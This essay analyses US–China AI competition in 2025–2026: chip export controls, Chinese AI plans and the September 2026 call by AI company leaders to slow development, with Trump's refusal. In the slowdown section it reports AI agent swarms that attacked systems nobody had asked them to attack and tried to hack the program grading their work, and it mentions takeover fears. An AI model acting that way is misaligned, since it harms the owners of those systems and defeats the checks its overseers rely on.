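Trump could not easily call the H200 obsolete, but in December 2025 he agreed to license it for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then pressed his staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The policy change was large, but it has earned Nvidia little so far.

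The administration kept talking about a race. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House still considered beating China in AI an "existential priority" that May. Officials hurrying to approve H200 sales probably meant a race for market share.

In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been using a gap in the rules to rent them in data centres abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A new rule requires a licence for this kind of remote access and, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, for chip sales to five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their customers.

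As of December 2026, a Chinese company can apply to buy an H200 and keep it, but needs permission to rent restricted chips in another country. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rental rule.

The new rule fits the stack argument badly. A Chinese developer who rents American chips abroad depends on American technology without owning any of it, which is surely the kind of dependence that Sacks wanted. The rule isn't an obvious favour to the chip industry either. Fear of smuggling is a better explanation. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and Democrats in the House of Representatives were demanding records about a Singapore investigation into diverted chips, according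 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the tightening also came as Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping. He may have wanted something to trade. AI had also advanced very quickly that year, and some officials may have started to take AGI more seriously. Any of these explanations would account for a stricter rule at about that time.

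### Chinese models on American computers

In 2026 the argument spread from chips to models. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was considering banning these models despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies.

A ban would affect many people in the United States. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies use them too. Patents filed in the United States rarely mention these models, which may mean that companies are reluctant to admit using them.

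Someone who holds the strict race belief has little reason to care about such a ban, because it would not deprive Chinese laboratories of any chips. The ban makes more sense as part of a contest for market share, since it would help American companies that charge for access to their own models. Nvidia has a different interest, because anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia can sell them whether the model is American or Chinese.

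The stack argument can support either side. Sacks counted both chips and models as part of the American stack, so a Chinese model running on an Nvidia chip is a partial success. Officials can call that winning or losing, depending on whether they care more about chips or models. Nvidia and other companies have argued that America needs its own widely used open models to stay ahead, which would let it compete with Chinese models without banning them.

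### Why Nvidia lost and then won

Nvidia opposed the controls from the beginning, and for most of that time it lost. A change in who made the decisions explains its later success better than a rise in what it had at stake. Its Chinese sales grew a great deal in dollars between 2022 and 2024, but they fell as a share of its revenue. Under Biden, Nvidia faced officials who had settled on their view of chips before they took office, worked largely in secret and had the support of most of the security agencies. Under Trump, Huang could talk to a president who was willing to bargain over chips, and few specialists were left to object.

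This suggests that commercial interests have the most influence when officials aren't convinced that selling chips is dangerous. Biden's officials were convinced, and they overruled a very powerful company. That makes it hard to dismiss talk of a race as a mere cover for profit, at least for chips before 2025. We can't tell from this whether they feared a stronger Chinese military or losing a race to AGI, because both fears led to the same controls and many officials probably had both.

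An internal strategy paper might settle the question. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in it by the summer of 2021, and a committee of the government's most senior security officials approved it. The staff wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people in Washington talked about AGI and nobody would have mentioned it just to follow a trend. If they argued that China must not reach AGI first, the strict race belief helped to shape the controls from the start. If they discussed only supercomputers, weapons and code-breaking, Buchanan is right that the case never needed AGI, and the officials who later spoke of a race were probably adding a new justification for an existing policy.

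## Does China share the race belief, and does it compete anyway?

American officials wrote the chip controls partly to stay ahead of China, but they could not be sure what China was aiming for. China's conduct helps test the rival explanations. If Beijing competes hard without believing that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage, then great powers can become rivals over AI without that belief. But if Beijing began to pursue AGI only after hearing Americans talk about a race, then the American belief in a race helped create one.

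Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that China is not in the race Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He thinks the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider today's methods a promising step towards it, but probably not enough.

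Many critics of the race story rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so his claim is worth checking against what Chinese leaders have written.

### What Chinese leaders have written

The Chinese government has expressed at least one version of the race belief. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and told officials to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". The government was describing AI as a contest between countries before most Americans were.

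But the council's reasons for wanting AI did not depend on reaching a decisive point before anyone else. It expected AI to bring new growth as the economy slowed, help care for an ageing population and strengthen national defence. It also thought AI could help keep order by detecting changes in what groups of people were thinking. It measured success mainly in money, with a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. Reaching that figure two years late would lose China some business, but the council did not suggest in the plan that it would cost the country its independence.

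Beijing's AI Plus initiative, which it set out in detail in 2025, aims to spread AI through industry and public services. Transformer calls it the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint and reports that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Xi Jinping (2026) made the same comparison in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

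Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and said it should be a "trusted tool" that always stays under human control. He also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", so he doesn't seem to regard it as ordinary factory equipment. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". These remarks are only weak evidence of what he believes, because he was speaking to foreign guests and celebrating a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. A leader who wanted to dominate the world with AI would not have announced it there.

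The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, is better evidence because Chinese ministries, banks and local governments have to act on it. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the translation EUCLERA published as *15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Despite its title, the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains that AGI received less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

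The planners also listed a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among their goals for brain science, and mentioned new drugs and a deep-sea space station a few lines away. They seem to treat general AI as one research topic among many. The Chinese term is also less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

Observers disagree about how competitive the tone of China's 15th Five-Year Plan is. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan "remarkably subdued" on AI. But in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He also finds military metaphors, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", and talk of "fierce international competition".

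The planners were calm about AGI and combative about dependence on foreign technology, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and quantum technology. But in EUCLERA's translation, the planners reserve such measures for a list that includes chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials, but not AI. Foreign governments could block sales of many of these goods to China, so the planners seem more worried about losing access to technology than about who reaches AGI first.

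### Money and computing power

Spending is usually better evidence than speeches, because a government or company that spends on one thing has to give up another. There is no good total for Chinese spending, but the known figures are much smaller than the $800 billion or more a year that American technology firms have committed to AI. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment. Even if the bank spent all of that on AI in a single year, that would be less than a fifth of the American figure. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

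These comparisons probably understate China's effort, since much of its support for technology comes through banks and local governments. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, notes that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Most of these firms probably don't build AI models, but some supply the companies that do.

Beijing has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which Transformer describes as a necessary step for any serious state effort to build AGI by scaling up models. The Five-Year Plan does call for a nationwide computing network that the government would monitor and schedule, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that its purpose is to send work to data centres that would otherwise stand idle. Only about 28 per cent of computing in China is done in the cloud, compared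 with about 60 per cent in the United States, so many small data centres are competing for the same scarce AI chips. The planners asked only for feasibility studies of the very largest AI clusters, whereas officials who thought that a few months could decide the century would presumably have started building them.

By the same test, however, Washington would not seem to be racing either. The American government has not pooled the country's computing power or started a Manhattan Project for AGI. In both countries, companies build the leading models. The largest difference is how much money and how many chips those companies have.

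China may therefore show roughly how hard a great power competes without the strict race belief. It has the same reasons as the United States to worry about a powerful rival and works on the same technology, but its leaders appear to see AI as more like electricity than like a decisive weapon. The United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year more than China on AI. The difference in belief can explain at most part of that gap, because Chinese companies also have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips.

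### Could China be racing without saying so?

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they limit that judgement to how China talks and behaves in public. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

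Not everyone in China means the same thing by AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. So does Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI. Someone who agreed with them would spend less on giant data centres and more on robots, and the new plan gives robots much greater prominence than before. American analysts who look only for giant data centres could therefore miss a Chinese attempt to reach AGI. But the planners want robots mainly for dangerous jobs and industries that are short of workers, and a country with an ageing population has reason to want those robots whether or not it is pursuing AGI.

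China's military also wants AI. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan gives priority to what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, which uses more autonomous systems and AI. Chinese generals can want these tools without expecting superintelligence, just as American generals can want targeting software. So although military AI is good evidence of rivalry, it is poor evidence that China holds the strict race belief.

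A secret project is harder to rule out. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A government might do this to protect an AGI programme, but it might equally do it to protect ordinary trade secrets or shield its executives from American pressure. A programme on the American scale would need enormous numbers of chips. Analysts have estimated how many restricted chips smugglers have brought into China, but they cannot identify everyone using them.

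The openness of Chinese laboratories counts against the idea of a secret race. Graylin points out that they usually release detailed papers on how they built their open models. Chinese leaders would be reckless to allow this if they thought that even a small lead in AI could become permanent. But a laboratory that is behind has less to lose by publishing, and may gain customers and researchers. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan would stop a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models private. If Beijing ordered several laboratories to stop publishing just as they caught up with the Americans, that would be a much stronger sign of the race belief than anything in the plan.

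### Too few chips or too little interest?

Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scaling. If so, they might behave like American companies with more of both. A lack of electricity is unlikely to be holding them back, since China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025.

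After Washington agreed to license sales of the H200 chip to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get its approval before buying any. Graylin observes that China was slowing down its own AI laboratories. If China's leaders had wanted AGI as soon as possible and lacked only the chips, they would have let companies buy every H200 they could get.

Beijing's reluctance is strong evidence that it doesn't think the finish line is close, but weaker evidence that it doesn't think there is one. Officials who wanted AGI but expected a contest lasting 15 years might accept a few slow years in return for a chip supply that Washington couldn't interrupt, and American licensing may have held up some of the sales. The episode also suggests that the state and the companies want different things, because Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres while their government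 discouraged them from buying legal ones.

### Who started it?

The 2017 plan was partly a reaction to other countries' AI strategies. The State Council wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were adopting them to become more competitive and protect their security, and concluded that China needed one too. The plan did not name the United States. It can't have been a reaction to American fear of losing an AI race to China, because it set off much of that fear.

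China's interest in AI was also older than the plan, and much of its early effort came from companies seeking customers and a government that wanted economic growth. In May 2016 the government issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, whose stated purpose was to create "new momentum for economic development". By the following summer, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), advertisements on the Shanghai metro offered English lessons taught by AI. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI before the government set any targets.

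So Americans did not create the contest by talking about it, and China would have wanted to lead in AI even if they had kept quiet. If each side's statements do alarm the other in a loop, one of the first steps was a Chinese document that frightened Americans. This is compatible with the constructivist explanation, which doesn't require Washington to have started the process.

### Reactions to words and reactions to acts

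Chinese leaders may have responded to what Americans did, such as restricting chips, or to what Americans said about a race. Either response could make the race belief a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, as long as the American acts came from that belief. But if China reacts mainly to acts, changing how Americans talk will not help much while the chip restrictions remain.

China's reaction to the chip controls is fairly easy to see. Officials wrote the previous Five-Year Plan before the October 2022 controls, and Triolo describes the new one as "sharper, more security-driven". ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans, and it would have led planners to write more about AI whatever Washington did. It explains less well why they focused on getting more out of limited hardware, which Schaefer attributes to the controls. But China's pursuit of technological self-reliance predates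 the controls, which made it more urgent. Jin and colleagues find it among the national priorities of both earlier plans, the first of which dates from 2016.

Jin and colleagues also measured how software developers responded to major American policy announcements by counting "forks" of projects related to large language models. A fork is a copy of a published project that another developer makes in order to change it. Around the announcements, forks rose by 0.143 a week for each project associated with China and by 0.012 for each one associated with the United States. The difference was greatest when the United States restricted computing power directly. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that make models smaller or cheaper to run.

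These are correlations, and a popular Chinese model released in the same weeks could have caused some of the rise. But a general surge of enthusiasm for AI would probably have raised the American numbers too. The simplest interpretation is that Chinese developers wanted technology that the US government could not take away.

Chinese decisions that resulted from American talk of a race are harder to find. In *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), a columnist for the state-run Global Times mocked American warnings as the latest episode in an "endless drama", which suggests that Chinese commentators at least hear this talk. An English introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts the Chinese approach with a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States, which it calls costly and risky. Some Chinese readers may see American talk of superintelligence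 as a mistake to avoid.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks race talk is more dangerous than this. Xiao argues that it encourages officials in both countries to mistake defensive steps for offensive ones, and that the resulting suspicion can reinforce itself. Wendt and Merton described the same process, and a Chinese scholar is well placed to notice it. But Xiao doesn't identify a Chinese policy that arose this way.

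Samm Sacks, a specialist at New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If this is common, American race talk could speed up Chinese AI by weakening the people who want to slow down, even if it persuades no one in Beijing to seek AGI. This is only one person's account, but researchers could check it by asking Chinese safety advocates which arguments they lost and when.

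Washington had just made a concession by allowing H20 sales again, so Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark is a plausible reason why Chinese officials told developers not to buy the chip. The officials may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and used the insult as an excuse. Either way, Lutnick had said that he wanted China to stay dependent, and had not mentioned reaching AGI first.

China kept pushing to make its own chips after Washington relaxed its export controls. The legislature adopted its new plan three months after the H200 decision, and the planners still demanded unconventional measures to produce Chinese chips. A realist would expect this, because a country that has lost a vital supply once will expect to lose it again, whatever the current American president allows.

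This supports one part of the self-fulfilling account, that American actions made China compete harder, at least over chips. The evidence that American talk led China to race for AGI is much weaker. Chinese planners did add half a sentence about AGI to the Five-Year Plan after several years in which Americans had talked about it a great deal. But AI had also improved enormously in that time, and Chinese founders had been asking for support, so any of the three could explain the addition.

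### Who in China gains from an American threat?

Chinese companies have interests in the rivalry too. When Washington restricted Nvidia's chips, it removed Chinese chip designers' strongest competitor. Triolo lists Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar and Enflame among the companies raising money on the stock market in late 2025 and early 2026. Their investors would suffer if Chinese laboratories could buy H200s freely, so Beijing's approval requirement protects those investors as well as the country's independence. Leaders of the chip industry published a paper just before the legislature met in March 2026, and Triolo finds that it takes the same approach as the plan. The industry may have influenced the planners or told them what it knew they wanted to hear.

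Local governments have gained from the enthusiasm for AI in a different way. Schaefer describes how they rushed to build data centres to meet national targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or any demand. Local officials can use a data centre to attract investment and meet a target, and can present it as a contribution to national strength. These data centres resemble the self-serving projects in Snyder's theory, except that the central government is now resisting some of them to try to stop the waste.

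Other Chinese companies lose from the rivalry. AI developers would generally prefer Nvidia's chips, and they worry more about each other than about the United States. Graylin describes companies fighting to survive in their home market, and says that both governments knew little about what DeepSeek had invented before it became prominent in January 2025. Competition among these companies improves Chinese AI whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in a race.

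We know much less about how Chinese companies lobby than about how American ones do, so it would be unfair to assume that China's chipmakers invented their government's fears. They also have less need to exaggerate than OpenAI, which had to warn Washington about what China might do, because they can point to American rules that already exist. Their influence may grow. Ben Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DigiChina that the new plan promises companies a larger part in national technology decisions. If Washington lifted all its controls, Chinese chipmakers would have a financial motive and a reasonable argument for warning Beijing that the controls could return.

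## What happened when leading AI firms asked to slow down?

American AI companies also stand to gain from their government's fears. If they talk about a race with China because it brings them contracts and keeps regulation light, they should keep doing so as long as it benefits them, and Washington should lose interest in the race once they stop. The closest thing to a test of whether the companies' interests sustain talk of a race came in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies called for slower AI development. President Trump refused, saying that America had to stay ahead of China.

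### Two orders and a ban

In May 2026 Trump reportedly postponed an order on AI oversight, giving the race with China as one reason. The order he signed on 2 June was largely about computer security. Its measures included a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified tests of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Companies could choose whether to have new models reviewed, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called him "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history".

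That same month the government was much stricter with Anthropic, banning its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity protections. Garekar notes that the government had to use export control law because the country has no law on AI safety. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the ban lasted twenty days, and the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. So even an administration that talked constantly about beating China would hold back some of America's best models when it saw a specific danger.

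### What the companies asked for

Anthropic had been moving towards a slowdown since at least June. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing 80 per cent of the company's code, and that a co-founder wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worried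 that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
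3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei wanted to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability. He was not proposing to stop training models, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed with the Anthropic chief that the industry should slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call the same day, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signaled agreement. They had either discussed the idea beforehand or saw little downside in supporting it. Their agreement also commits them to less than Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in.

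Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. According to Parekh, who agrees with him, Huang voiced his dissent two days before the essay, so he was not reacting to its details.

### The refusal

Trump told reporters on a trip to Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he phoned Huang while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that fears of AI were "a hoax". He wrote online that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

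David Sacks, the investor who had shaped much of Trump's AI policy, thought the companies had a lot to gain. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that protect established companies by burdening newer ones. He also pointed out that AI companies could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should slow down without pretending to need anyone's permission.

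Trump and Sacks both opposed the firms' call to slow down, but their arguments conflict. Trump thought strong regulation would ruin the companies, while Sacks thought they would profit from it. If Trump was right, the companies were asking for something that would hurt them, which is good evidence that they meant what they said.

After the firms' call to slow down, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), it has four layers of safeguards, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards,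 and leaves room for later legislation.

The companies got a voluntary version of the first step of Amodei's plan, but no agreement to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Huang could sign it easily because nothing in the terms would reduce chip sales.

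Trump's tone softened further in the autumn. In October he announced a government task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Over ten weeks he became more willing to admit that AI was dangerous, but competition with China still limited what he would do about it.

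### The companies kept the race story

The test is imperfect because the companies were still saying that America was in a race. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and warned that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. In an earlier paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

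Amodei (2026) kept to this position in a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It recommended safety talks with China but supported keeping the export controls.

Someone can believe in the race and still want to slow down. If America is a year ahead and uses six months of that lead to make its models safer, it is still ahead. The companies and the president therefore disagreed mainly about how large America's lead was and how dangerous the models were. When Trump rejected the call, he rejected a conclusion that some believers in the race had drawn from their belief. The belief's promoters still supported it, so we can't say that it lasted without their support. But OpenAI and others had taught Washington to expect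 them to use the race as an argument against slowing down, and that argument remained in use after the call.

Trump may also hold the strict race belief less firmly than his slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins," suggests. He had agreed to license the H200 chip for China, which is hard to reconcile with that belief, and he told Huang's audience that robots would not take over the world. He may have meant that AI would make the winner rich, since Garekar reports that he saw it as supercharging the economy.

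### What each explanation predicted

Realists could have predicted the refusal, because a state that worries about its relative position will not readily slow down while its main rival keeps going, whatever its companies want. They could also have predicted trouble with the third step of Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate while America keeps its lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that to get a mutual deal, Washington would have to threaten to slow down Chinese AI.

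Realism explains Trump's response to the danger less well. A swarm of agents that took over the internet would harm America too, so a government concerned with survival ought to take the warning seriously even if it refuses to slow down, but Trump called the warning a hoax. The June ban looks more like the behaviour realists expect, as does the hotline for AI incidents that Washington set up with Beijing around the time of Xi Jinping's September visit. A realist can say that Trump was speaking for the public while his government acted more carefully, but that explanation comes after the fact.

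Constructivists could also have predicted the refusal. Officials had written the race into strategies and budgets, so constructivists would expect them to defend it even if some of its early promoters had second thoughts. Since a refusal was likely under both explanations, it is weak evidence for one over the other.

The episode seems to fit part of Snyder's idea of blowback, in which people lose control of a self-serving story they spread. For years AI companies had told Washington that regulation would hand victory to China, and when some of them wanted limits, the president answered them with their own argument. Blowback also requires that officials came to believe the story partly because of the companies, and that they now believe it without anyone's interests sustaining it. Trump was already fighting China over tariffs and Huawei before most people in Washington had heard of AGI, so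 his belief may not have come from the companies. Interests may also still sustain that belief, since the people who shared his view of the slowdown included Huang, whose company sells chips, and Sacks, a technology investor.

Snyder's account of a logrolling bargain that no group can easily leave fits better. Developers, chipmakers and investors had all benefited from light regulation justified as a way to win the race, and in September only some of the developers asked for a slowdown. Nvidia and the large investors would have had to ask for one too before we could tell whether the race story could survive without any industry support.

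The request for restraint by the heads of competing AI companies counts against the simplest political-economy explanation. It predicted that AI developers would resist limits on their own products, as they had when they cited China to oppose state laws. Amodei had also expected money to be an obstacle. In an essay that Axios reported on in January 2026, eight months before the request, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain.

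The same explanation did predict Nvidia's opposition. Huang had consistently favoured selling more chips to more customers, and customers need fewer chips in a slower race. But we could not have used the explanation to predict that Nvidia would have more influence than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft together. If we infer that Nvidia had the most influence from the fact that the president agreed with it, we assume what we wanted to explain.

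### Could self-interest explain the call?

Critics suggested several self-interested reasons why developers might want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

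Wanting to protect a lead might explain why a leading company would support a slowdown, but not why OpenAI and xAI, which were behind, agreed. A limit on how fast the best models improve would also restrain the leading companies most, and might let smaller ones catch up. A company seeking regulatory capture would benefit more from paperwork requirements that its small competitors could not afford to meet.

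The companies' wish to coordinate gives critics a stronger argument. Competitors usually can't agree to hold back their products, because antitrust law treats such agreements as a way of cheating customers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

AI companies could profit from slowing down together. Suppose two hypothetical developers each spend $50 billion a year on new models and share $120 billion of revenue equally, so each makes a profit of $10 billion. If both cut their spending to $30 billion and keep their customers, each makes $30 billion. If only one cuts its spending, it loses half its revenue to the other and makes nothing, while its competitor makes $40 billion. Neither would slow down alone, and each would be tempted to break an informal promise. Both would gain from an agreement that the government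 enforced, even if AI posed no danger. Nvidia would lose much of the combined $40 billion a year that the developers stopped spending.

But a developer that was truly afraid of its own models could not afford to slow down alone either, so it would also ask for permission to coordinate. We therefore can't infer a company's motive from the request. The companies' response to a narrow antitrust exemption would help reveal it. The exemption would let them agree on safety tests and training limits under public supervision, but ban any discussion of prices or customers. A company that mainly wanted less competition would have little use for such an exemption.

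Sacks's point about liability is sound but incomplete. A company that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to prevent one, which is what liability law is for. That motive is selfish, but it depends on the danger being real, so someone who thinks AI risk is a hoax can't also claim that the companies asked to slow down because they feared paying for the damage.

Developers also need to keep their staff. A few days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A call to slow down could help a company recruit and keep such people. Amodei acknowledges this, and thinks the pressure makes other companies behave better.

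Most of these motives are plausible, and critics had suspected some of them for years. But many critics had also explained the companies' earlier opposition to regulation as self-interest, so they can't count the call to slow down as a successful prediction.

### What it cost them

The call would be better evidence of conviction if it had required the companies to give up a lot. Amodei himself says a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", so the proposal required Anthropic to give up little unless its competitors did the same. Its one immediate commitment, to embedded evaluators, is inconvenient and could expose embarrassing failures, but is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

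Anthropic suffered more political damage in Washington. The government had already banned its models that summer and was a large potential customer, and Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters. *Hey Dario* (2026), the Washington Free Beacon's conservative attack on the call, says Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". If Anthropic had only wanted favours from this administration, it would have kept quiet.

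Investors were more forgiving. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. On 19 November the company sold about $81 billion of shares, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The buyers either doubted that a slowdown would happen or expected Anthropic to be just as profitable if it did.

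OpenAI said it would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay is a real sacrifice for a company that spends so much, though Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and more independent. During Altman's speech introducing them, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Unlike Google and Microsoft, OpenAI therefore had a damaged reputation to repair, which gave it a reason to support the call.

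By November, according to Amodei, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. In his second essay, he proposed a law that would require testing and set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary from early December, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with wanting to pace itself too, but complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

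The firms did change their conduct, mostly in ways that wouldn't put a company far behind if its competitors carried on. Developers who sincerely wanted to slow down but faced commercial competition would behave this way, and so would developers who wanted credit for caution without giving up much. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could distinguish the two by saying how much of its lead Anthropic would give up if no other company followed.

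## Would changing the story change the competition?

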